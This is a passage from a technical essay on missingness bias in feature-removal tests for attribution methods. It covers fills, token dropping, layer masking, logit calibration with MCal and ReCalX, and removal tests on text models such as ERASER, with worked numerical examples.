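Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, averaging is the only way to extend a classifier to incomplete inputs while obeying the laws of probability. For example, if the classifier would give 0.9 to half of the images that match the visible part and 0.3 to the other half, its prediction from the visible part alone should be 0.6.

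A constant fill also satisfies these laws, but only for an imaginary dataset in which the removed features always have the fill's value. The mean is slightly better justified because it gives the same answer as averaging when the features are independent and the model is linear. However, pixels in photographs are not independent, and deep networks are not linear.

### Should the replacement fit the rest of the input?

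The formula draws replacements that fit the visible features. A researcher can instead take the missing values from a random example in the dataset, regardless of the visible features, as the usual implementation of SHAP does. The two procedures give the same result when the features are unrelated, but measure different things when they are correlated.

Suppose a model receives a person's height and shoe size, both in standard deviations from the average, and outputs only the height. The two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the person has a value of 2 for both. If only the shoe size is visible, the expected height is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

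| Visible features | Output with fitting replacements | Output with independent replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Height and shoe size | 2 | 2 |
| Height only | 2 | 2 |
| Shoe size only | 1.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With independent replacements, the Shapley value gives height all the credit, 2, and shoe size none. With fitting replacements, height gets the average of 2 − 0 and 2 − 1.6, which is 1.2, and shoe size gets the average of 1.6 − 0 and 2 − 2, which is 0.8. Shoe size gets 40 per cent of the credit although the model does not use it.

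The choice of replacement also affects the Deletion test. With independent replacements, removing height first gives an area of 0.5, and removing shoe size first gives 1.5. With fitting replacements, the areas are 1.3 and 1.5. The correct order, height first, still scores better, but the difference shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 because the visible shoe size reveals most of the missing height.

Picard and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test follows a faithful attribution and removes the snow first, the inpainter uses the husky and the remaining snow to fill the gap with more snow, so the score stays high. If the test removes the husky instead, the inpainter replaces it with snow, which adds evidence for "husky". The faithful attribution therefore scores worse than one that highlights the animal.

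Averaging over many fills does not solve this problem if most husky photographs in the inpainter's training data contain snow, because nearly every plausible background will then be snowy. The average correctly shows that the snow adds little information about the scene beyond what the husky provides. It does not show whether the classifier relies on snow, which a developer may want to know.

Using independent replacements would answer that question more directly, but it creates strange combinations. Li and Ting object that these mixtures do not come from the distribution on which the classifier learned its task. They accept that the mixtures show how a model behaves across all possible inputs, but think this has limited practical use. That seems too dismissive when the aim is to find out which features a model uses, since shoe size correctly received no credit with independent replacements.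 A stronger, practical objection is that an independent replacement on a photograph is a patch from an unrelated picture, with visible edges and misplaced objects, so it can bring back the bias that realistic fills were meant to remove.

### A fill that is empty for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill should not depend on the photograph, because any fill that fits the photograph retains information about it. They fill with the kind of image described earlier, which produces no activity in the layer just before the output and looks different for each network.

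They build it from waves, since any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Picard and colleagues set the magnitudes $r$ to their average over the dataset, which gives the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. They then adjust the phases $\varphi$ to make the activity as small as possible:

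$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the layer before the output.

On ResNet-50, this fill removed information more efficiently than the existing ones and kept the images closer to the training data. The comparison somewhat favours it, because Picard and colleagues measure removal by how low the logits are, and an image with little activity before the last layer naturally produces low logits.

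Zero activity also does not guarantee that the image is familiar. In the earlier example with three training images, the fill would lie at (0, 0), about 3.2 from its nearest neighbour at (3, 1). The filled photograph at (3, 0) was only 1 away from that neighbour. In general, the distance from (0, 0) to the nearest training image equals the length of the shortest training feature vector, which need not be small.

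The search minimises the network's activity for the complete fill, but a Deletion test pastes only fragments of it next to, say, a dog's ear or a patch of grass. A fragment can form edges with its surroundings and activate the network even if the complete fill does not. The search may also stop at an imperfect solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.

Their results support the fill as a better compromise between the two criteria. They do not show that it gives a more accurate ranking of attribution methods, because showing that would require a case where the correct ranking is known.

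### Rendering the scene again without the part

A researcher can remove an object from a computer-generated scene and render the scene again to show what was behind it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a dataset of this kind before they developed their single-patch test. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 species of cartoon-like birds. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn at random from 2,592 possibilities. The researchers also varied the viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

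Rendering solves only part of the problem, because a bird without a beak is still unusual. Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the training images. When several species matched the remaining parts, they trained the network to assign them equal probability. This teaches the network to treat a missing beak as an unknown beak, and it ensures that the altered test images resemble the training images.

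The main test works like their later single-patch test, but removes each of the bird's five parts in turn. It calculates the rank correlation between the five drops in the logit and the attribution's scores for the parts, then converts the average correlation $\rho$ to a scale from 0 to 1 with $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho$, so 0.5 means no correlation. Other tests in the framework check sufficiency and comprehensiveness by keeping or removing all the parts that an attribution marks as important.

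Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, although most were good at finding the important areas. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The order of the methods, including the positions of RISE and gradient times input, also changed between networks. Since the evaluation used no painted fill, this suggests that missingness bias is not the only cause of disagreements between networks in ordinary removal tests.

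The weak rankings may partly reflect the design of the dataset. It has only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two species rarely share four of their five parts. For the tail, which has nine versions, the expected number of other species that match a bird's remaining four parts is 49 × 8/2,591, or about 0.15, and it is lower for the other parts. An ideal classifier could therefore usually name the species after losing any one part, so the differences between the five drops in logit may be a poor measure of which parts it needs. Hesse and colleagues suggest instead that the attribution methods cannot convey relative importance, or that a heat map is too simple a description of the network.

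The results apply only indirectly to photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, and their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. In real photographs, however, backgrounds often help identify the object, and networks learn to use them. The test also requires a network trained on the artificial birds, so it cannot be used to check attributions for an existing medical or ImageNet classifier. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images, which still require choosing a fill.

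## Can the classifier be made to handle missing features?

Every fill replaces the removed pixels with other values, which the classifier processes like the rest of the image. Researchers can either change how the network runs so that it skips the removed region, or let it process the fill and correct the output afterwards. Skipping the region is easiest in a vision transformer.

### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

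In token dropping, Jain and colleagues leave the removed patches' tokens out of the self-attention layers, and the other tokens keep their positions. Self-attention can work with the reduced set because it takes a weighted average over whichever tokens are present. Let $s_i$ be the score that measures how relevant token $i$ is to the token being updated, and let $K$ be the set of tokens that remain. The weight of token $i$ is

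$$w_i = \frac{\exp s_i}{\sum_{j \in K} \exp s_j}$$

Suppose the snout, paw and sleeve have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a researcher drops the snout's token, the paw and sleeve share all the weight, with 0.73 and 0.27. If the researcher paints the snout black instead, the black patch still has a token, which would supply 42 per cent of the average if its score were, say, 1.

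An equivalent technique, attention masking, leaves the token in place but stops other tokens from attending to it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it for a model that answers questions about images, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information. The paper compares masking with several substitutes, including replacing each absent token with the dataset's average token. The average token is still a constant fill, since the network processes it.

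Dropping tokens removes the fill colour and the artificial edges around it. Jain and colleagues' transformer, ViT-S, showed less bias with dropped tokens than with black patches. The network was the same in both cases, so removing the colour and edges probably explains the difference.

### What dropping tokens leaves in place

Token dropping makes a transformer completely insensitive to the colour of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that this is also true of the mask's shape, but the shape is still available to the network because the remaining tokens encode their positions. If someone drops exactly the tokens that cover a bird, the remaining positions surround a bird-shaped gap. Training only on complete images doesn't teach a network what such gaps mean, but a network retrained on masks that follow the objects could learn to recognise an object from the shape of the gap, as it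 could from the shape of a grey fill.

An input with dropped patches is still unusual for the classifier. A standard transformer for images of 224 by 224 pixels always receives 196 patches in training. If all had equal weight, each would contribute about 0.5 per cent of the average. With 49 patches left, each would contribute about 2 per cent, so a misleading patch would have four times the influence. Jain and colleagues found that training ViT-S with dropped tokens hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that this network coped well without that training, though other transformers may not.

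Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, claim that an image with dropped tokens stays within the model's natural input space. Their method makes this fairly plausible, because it drops only one of the 196 tokens at a time. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class for the whole image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, the influence of the token is

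$$\delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

The measure of background reliance is the average influence of the tokens outside the object's bounding box divided by the average influence of those inside it. An average of 0.003 outside and 0.002 inside gives 1.5, and any value above 1 suggests that the model relies on the background. A remove-and-classify test departs much further from normal conditions because it eventually drops nearly every token. The 2025 version of the paper supports its general claim with example images that transformers classify correctly after losing tokens and that a ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking. These examples are weak evidence because there are only a few of them and they change both the network and the removal method.

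### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop. Balasubramanian and Feizi's technique, layer masking, approximates the same effect by sending the mask through the network alongside the image. Each convolutional layer works as follows:

1. Set the hidden cells of the layer's input to zero.
2. Fill a narrow rim inside the hole with the average of the neighbouring visible cells, and repeat until the rim is as wide as the layer's filter.
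3. Apply the layer's original filters.
4. Update the mask for the next layer. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of the input cells under the filter was visible.

The rim prevents the artificial edge. In the earlier row of pixels with brightness 0.6, the last two are hidden. If they are set to zero, the filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives −0.6 at the border. If the first hidden pixel instead takes its neighbour's value of 0.6, the filter gives 0. ROAD also fills holes from their neighbours, but only once, in the image. Layer masking repeats the step before every convolution and discards the interior of the hole each time.

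Layer masking also changes the last step before classification, when the network averages each feature map over the whole image. Suppose a map has four cells: two visible ones that hold 2 and 4, and two hidden ones that hold 0. The ordinary average is 1.5, so the hidden cells would make the feature look weak. Layer masking divides this average by the visible share, one half, and gets 3, the average of the visible cells.

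Layer masking keeps the network's original weights, and when nothing is hidden, the network computes exactly what it would without masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi chose it over retraining partly because a retrained network is only a surrogate for the one a researcher wants to explain.

They compared it with black and grey fills on ResNet-50. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole range of removal. The Quickshift algorithm divides an image into irregular regions of similar colour.

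| Regions removed | Order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel squares | Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Superpixels of similar size | Random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| Quickshift regions | Random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| 16-pixel squares | Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Quickshift regions | Most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

The advantage is largest for random squares, the most maze-like masks. With half of each image removed this way, ResNet-50 still classified over 70 per cent of the images correctly. The advantage almost vanishes when the most salient Quickshift regions are removed first. That is reassuring, because a technique that kept accuracy high in that case might be letting the classifier use the removed content.

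Replacing the rim with zeros removed most of layer masking's advantage over a grey fill. Averaged over all kinds of region and all orders, accuracy was 0.560 with layer masking, 0.450 when zeros replaced the rim, and 0.440 with a grey fill.

### Does layer masking hide the outline?

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether the network uses the shape of the removed area. They removed the labelled object from each image along its outline. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and removed the area covered by the rearranged mask instead. This mask has the same area but no recognisable shape. If the outline of a pair of sunglasses helps the network guess "sunglasses", accuracy should fall less when the outline is intact.

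Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with rearranged ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude from this large gap that layer masking relies least on the mask's shape. However, the rearranged mask usually uncovers part of the object, and a network that makes better use of visible content benefits more from this. The gap would therefore be larger for layer masking even if shape played no role. The low accuracy with object-shaped masks is better evidence, because layer masking disturbs the network least and so should have the highest accuracy there unless the other fills reveal something about the object.

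Layer masking is not always the best choice. On a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, a grey fill worked best for classes such as "pizza" when the mask had been rearranged and part of the object was visible. The network had learned to handle grey, though it still used the outlines of some objects.

### Better explanations from LIME

Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi computed LIME scores for 512 images with each technique, then replaced the 20 highest-ranked regions with grey and measured accuracy. For square patches, accuracy fell to 0.701 with explanations based on black fill, 0.609 with grey fill and 0.334 with layer masking (lower is better). Layer masking's advantage cannot come from using the same fill in the explanation and the test, because the test used grey.

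This also helps to interpret Jain and colleagues' top-K test, in which LIME's explanation of a ResNet-50 did no better than random scores. They blamed the test's black fill, but LIME had used the same fill to produce its explanation. Balasubramanian and Feizi's test also painted over patches, yet it clearly separated the three sets of explanations. Poor explanations therefore probably account for much of Jain and colleagues' result, although the two tests used different colours and scored the output differently.

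### Correcting the logits with MCal

Both techniques require access to the inside of the network. MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, needs only its logits. The classifier processes the filled image as usual, and a small trained function then corrects the result. If there are $m$ classes and $z$ is the list of $m$ logits, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m$-by-$m$ matrix and $b$ a list of $m$ constants. Such a function is called an affine map. The constants can raise or lower each class, and the matrix can rescale the logits and mix them.

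Suppose a classifier gives one brain scan logits of 3 for "tumor" and 1 for "healthy", and gives another scan logits of 0 for "tumor" and 3 for "healthy". Black patches lower every "tumor" logit by 1 and raise every "healthy" logit by 2. The scans now have logits of (2, 3) and (−1, 5), so the classifier calls both healthy. Adding 1 to each "tumor" logit and subtracting 2 from each "healthy" logit restores the original values.

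To find $W$ and $b$, Sridhar and colleagues collect pairs of images, each with an intact version and a version with randomly chosen features removed. They then minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected output for the filled version and the class $c$ that the classifier predicted for the intact version. The loss for one pair is

$$-R(z)_c + \ln \sum_k \exp R(z)_k$$

The true label plays no part. If the classifier mistakes an intact healthy scan for a tumour, MCal learns to reproduce the mistake.

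The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, because each corrected logit is a linear function of $W$ and $b$, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution, which can happen when retraining a whole network. Many choices of $W$ and $b$ reach the minimum, because adding the same number to every entry of $b$ changes no probability. However, they all give the training examples the same probabilities, so the choice between them matters little.

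The guarantee covers only the training loss. It does not ensure that the correction works on new images, that an affine map is flexible enough, or that the resulting explanations are faithful. Sridhar and colleagues also measure success by how far the predicted classes shift, but they cannot minimise this shift directly because it changes in jumps.

The right correction depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate calibrator, with its own $W$ and $b$, for each removal rate. They used 16 rates for images and 10 for text and tables, and applied the calibrator whose rate was closest to that of the input. Each calibrator took five seconds or less to fit.

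A calibrator for four classes has 20 parameters, but one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have 1,001,000. With so many parameters, it can fit a small set of training pairs perfectly and still fail on new images. Sridhar and colleagues recommend penalising large weights in such cases, or letting each corrected logit depend only on the original logit of the same class.

### Results on images, text and tables

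Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for tabular data. They replaced removed features with black patches in images, a placeholder word in questions and the column mean in tabular data. The table shows the divergence between the predicted class shares with and without removal, where zero means no shift. "Built-in removal" means attention masking in the two transformers and XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

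| Dataset | Original | Retrained | Built-in removal | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
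| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest value on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining was about ten times better. But the comparison with retraining is uneven, because MCal used a separate calibrator for each removal rate, while retraining produced one network for all of them. When Sridhar and colleagues used one calibrator for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining. With longer training on the tabular data, retraining did better in some cases and the single calibrator in others.

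Built-in removal doubled the shift on the breast cancer table and nearly tripled it on cardiotocography, probably because each split in an XGBoost tree sends missing values down a default branch. If the training data contain few missing values, there is little basis for choosing that branch, so a model can accept missing values without having learned to handle them.

The same may be true of transformers. Attention masking slightly increased the shift on brain scans and reduced it only a little on the other images, whereas token dropping almost eliminated the skew in Jain and colleagues' ImageNet tests. The task may partly explain the difference, since some of the shift on brain scans is correct when random removal hides the tumour.

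A shift of zero is therefore not always the right target. Suppose that half of a set of scans show a tumour and that random removal hides half of the tumours. A perfect observer would see a tumour in 25 per cent of the scans and call the other 75 per cent healthy, since two thirds of those really are. The divergence from the original 50 and 50 would be

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.5} + 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} \approx 0.13$$

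This is about as large as the values for the uncorrected classifiers. MCal's much lower values may mean that it uses other evidence in the logits, such as traces of the tumour's effect on surrounding tissue. They may also mean that it predicts "tumor" more often than the visible evidence justifies.

### Correcting confidence without changing the prediction

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose a more cautious correction, ReCalX. They warn that arbitrary processing of the output might distort the behaviour an explanation is supposed to describe, so ReCalX only divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. It fits a separate temperature to the true labels for each range of removal rates, so that a class given a probability of 0.7 is correct about 70 per cent of the time.

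For the scan with filled logits of 2 for "tumor" and 3 for "healthy", a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "healthy" from 0.73 to 0.62. The prediction is still "healthy", because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So ReCalX can make a classifier less overconfident on filled images, but it cannot undo a skew towards one class.

Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal did better than temperature scaling, but this comparison is not very informative because their measure counts only predicted classes, which a positive temperature cannot change. On seven datasets, temperature scaling left the shift within 0.005 of the original. On MedMCQA, it apparently raised the shift from 0.189 to 0.781. No positive temperature could do that, so the figure probably reflects an error or a failed fit.

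They also compared MCal with vector scaling, which multiplies each logit by its own weight and adds a constant. On the breast cancer table, vector scaling left a shift of 0.108, against 0.00002 for MCal. That table has two classes, so only the difference between the two corrected logits matters, and vector scaling can produce every difference that MCal's full matrix can. MCal's advantage on this table therefore probably comes from fitting it to filled inputs at each removal rate rather than from its larger matrix.

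### Does the correction hide what mattered?

An explanation of a corrected model may not apply to the original model. This is true to some extent of any way of removing features, since a classifier built for complete images has no defined output for an image with a hole, and token dropping, layer masking and fills each define one. MCal differs because it is trained to recover the original prediction after evidence has been removed. If it succeeded completely, removing the decisive feature would not change the prediction, and a remove-and-classify test would show no feature to be important.

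MCal cannot always recover the classifier's prediction for the intact image, because its only input is the logits of the filled image. Suppose that 100 filled scans have identical logits and that the classifier predicted "tumor" for 30 of the intact versions. MCal must give all 100 the same output, and its loss is lowest when that output is a "tumor" probability of 0.3.

MCal can, however, amplify a weak trace. Return to the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, and suppose that the face has a very small effect as well. Let the background and the face each count as +1 for a husky and −1 for a wolf, and let the "husky" logit exceed the "wolf" logit by

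$$d = 4 \times \text{background} + 0.1 \times \text{face}$$

For an intact husky photograph, $d$ is 4.1 and the probability of "husky" is 0.98. Removing the background reduces $d$ to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52, so the test correctly shows that the background was decisive. But the sign of $d$ still indicates the original prediction, so MCal can lower its loss by multiplying $d$ by 40, which brings the probability after removal back to 0.98.

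With the uncorrected model, removing the background first gives a Deletion area of 0.63, and removing the face first gives 0.86. After the correction, the areas are 0.86 and 0.87. The right order still scores better, but the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.01. ReCalX can have the same problem, since a temperature of 1/40 has the same effect. A correction that keeps the predicted class may still change how much each feature matters.

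ROAR has a more serious version of this weakness, because a new network can learn to use faces even if the original ignored them entirely. If the face had no effect on the original logits, MCal would have nothing to amplify. MCal also trains on randomly chosen masks, so it cannot learn to infer the class from the masks' shape.

### What accuracy and sufficiency can settle

Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration improved accuracy at every removal rate, although the caption to the same results calls the accuracies comparable. If accuracy holds up, the calibrator is not just guessing classes at random in the right proportions, which would be enough to satisfy their main measure. But this does not show that the corrected model uses the same evidence as the original. In the husky example, the correction raises accuracy on filled images because the corrected model also uses the face.

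Their evidence that MCal improves explanations comes from applying LIME and SHAP to the brain scans. In the sufficiency test, they kept only the top-ranked patches and measured how far the output for the predicted class fell. It fell less with MCal, which they interpret as a sign of a more accurate ranking. The output also fell less with MCal when they removed the top-ranked patches and kept the rest, which they interpret as a sign of a more robust model.

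A smaller fall after removing the top-ranked patches is a worse result in a Deletion test. Suppose the uncorrected output falls by 0.4 when only the top patches remain and by 0.6 when they are removed. A correction that halved every change would reduce these falls to 0.2 and 0.3, even if the ranking stayed the same. Such damping would produce both of the paper's results, so they do not show that the rankings improved. Testing a random ordering on the corrected model would show how much of the gain occurs regardless of the ranking.

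Individual examples at most suggest that calibration improves explanations. After calibration, LIME gave less weight to the borders of the brain scans. In an exam question answered by the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, calibration increased the weight of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a hallmark of the drug reaction in question. Both changes make the explanations more plausible, but Sridhar and colleagues say that the second still needs review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness. A better check would be to plant a known cue in the training data and measure whether calibration helps LIME find it.

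### How superficial is the bias?

Sridhar and colleagues argue more broadly from MCal's success that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the output. Earlier researchers had treated it as a flaw deep in the network. Jain and colleagues' results seem to support the earlier view, since a ResNet's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph by the time a quarter of it was black.

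Both findings can be true, because Jain and colleagues looked only at the top class. As in the earlier example, black patches may raise the "crossword puzzle" logit to 5 while "dog" stays at 4. The prediction is then unrelated to the photograph, but the logits still contain the evidence for a dog, and MCal could recover it by lowering the "crossword puzzle" logit. If patched photographs of a dog and a flatworm instead produced the same logits, no correction of the output could tell them apart.

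Applying layer masking only in the first half of ResNet-50 produced about 70 per cent of its full gain in accuracy over black patches, which suggests that the patches do much of their harm in the early layers. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not examine whether the evidence still reaches the logits despite this harm.

Sridhar and colleagues' image experiments used a transformer and medical images with few classes. Both choices make the bias easier to correct, because transformers cope better with painted patches and the small calibrator needed for few classes can be trained on few examples. Sridhar and colleagues accept that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. A further experiment could fit MCal to a ResNet-50 with black patches on ImageNet and compare its accuracy with that of layer masking on the same masks. This would show how much of the lost accuracy a correction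 of the logits can recover.

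## Does the bias also affect tests on text and language models?

A language model accepts texts of almost any length, so a researcher can delete a word without putting anything in its place. Some language models also learn a symbol that stands for a hidden word, and standard image networks have no equivalent. This makes removing a word easier than removing part of a photograph, but the output can still change for reasons unrelated to the removed word.

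### Four ways to remove a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Suppose a classifier reads the review "The film was not good" and gives "negative" a probability of 0.9. A researcher who wants to remove "not" has four common options:

| Method | What the model receives | What is unnatural |
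|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was good" | The grammar is fine, but the meaning is reversed |
| Mask token | "The film was", a symbol for a hidden word, "good" | Ordinary text does not contain the symbol |
| Zero embedding | Five positions, with only zeros in the fourth | Ordinary words do not have this embedding |
| Attention mask | The other four words, still numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5 | The numbering has a gap |

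Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" gives the most natural text, but it is a poor way to remove the word. The sentence now praises the film, so the probability of "negative" might fall to 0.05. A reader who knew that a word was missing would be unsure and might say 0.5. The further fall from 0.5 to 0.05 comes from evidence that the deletion created. An altered input can therefore look just like the training data and still violate the assumption that removal changes nothing else. Deleting "good" instead leaves a fragment, "The film was not".

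### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the standard text versions of the removal test. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives its predicted class $j$ for text $x$. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation picks out, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Then

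$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose an explanation of the film review picks out "not good". If the model assigns "negative" a probability of 0.5 for "The film was" and 0.85 for "not good", comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.05.

For explanations that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and average the drops with the AOPC formula from the image tests. Unlike a complete Deletion test, this version never removes more than half the text.

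They applied it to classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for the gradient method and 0.058 for random scores. Random scores did not beat a real method on any of the five datasets where they used BERT. The reversal that black squares caused on ResNet-50 doesn't seem to carry over to text, probably because scattered gaps in a text don't resemble one of the classes, as black squares can resemble a maze or a crossword.

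Both scores are easy to inflate because a program can distinguish altered texts from complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* added a step that detects altered texts and changes the classifier's output only for them. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy on complete texts, stayed at 58.2. The manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that a good score can depend entirely on inputs the model would never receive in use.

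### Predictions that depend on the random seed

Hooker and colleagues had objected that nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this argument too weak. They reply that, for one trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output, and that a model familiar with the altered text would be a different model.

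Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input the output depends heavily on things the data did not settle. These include the model's random starting weights and its prior, meaning the tendencies built into its design. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

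They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, which never appears in the training data for this task. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "terrible" a "negative" probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8. The comprehensiveness of "terrible" is then 0.65 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. The example shows that the size of a score can be arbitrary, but not that a ranking can be, because the mask token shifts the scores of all "negative" words by the same amount.

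Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten BERT models and ten models of its successor RoBERTa on each of two tasks, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy fell least with attention masks and mask tokens. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with attention masks.

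The fifth method averages the output over words that BERT suggests for the gaps, much like averaging over inpainted images. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method, possibly because plausible words add evidence of their own. For example, BERT might fill the gap in "The film was … good" with "very". But as with images, lower accuracy does not prove that a method is worse.

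Their remedy is to add an altered copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it raised BERT's accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods.

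The training also changed the explanation scores. The table gives results for SNLI in percentage points. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, and Parallel Local Search searches directly for the words with the best score.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, trained on altered texts | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, trained on altered texts |
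|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

Anchors clearly beat LIME on sufficiency with the standard model but did worse than LIME after the new training. So the choice of training can reverse a comparison between methods on text, as fine-tuning did for images. Part of the change may be genuine, since the two models may rely on different words. The search method's score also got much worse. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

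### Models that have learned what a mask means

The original training of BERT and RoBERTa used mask tokens, but it hid only about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text. A removal test can hide every token, and fine-tuning on complete texts may erase what a model learned about mask tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* therefore hides a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100 per cent, in half of each training batch. A researcher can then test the model without retraining it.

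The paper checks whether fine-tuning on masked texts works by hiding every word. This leaves only the text's length, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, but models fine-tuned on masked texts reached that level. The paper also compares the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on masked validation texts. The test texts looked consistently familiar only after masked fine-tuning. However, this kind of statistical test can only detect unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot prove that the texts were familiar.

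The paper's removal test recomputes the attribution after each step. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", hiding one may make the other more important, and a fixed ranking would not reflect this. The score compares the resulting curve with the curve for random removal. It is 0 if the two match and 100 if the first step lowers performance to the level for fully masked text.

On film reviews, the gradient method scored 40.4, and Integrated Gradients scored 45.3 without the signs of its scores and 105.6 with them. Hiding one word at a time, the text version of occlusion, scored 171.3, and a search for the best-scoring order scored 187.3. Scores above 100 are possible because a method that uses signs can rank the misleading words last, so the words that remain push the model towards the wrong class. The top two methods had an advantage, since occlusion uses the same mask token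 as the test and the search optimises the test's own measure.

Masks may not be neutral, even for a model trained with them. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added extra mask tokens to the input of LLaDA, a language model that generates text by filling in masked positions. Performance fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. With repeated dots instead of masks, it fell by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects.

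A model can also use the mask token to produce its answer. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. The model's diagnosis comes from a mask token at the end of the text. When they masked the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, the effects on the prediction were weak or even negative. They conclude that the explanations are not faithful. That may be right, but the test also added copies of the token that the model uses for its answer, which could have disturbed the prediction.

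### Language models without a mask token

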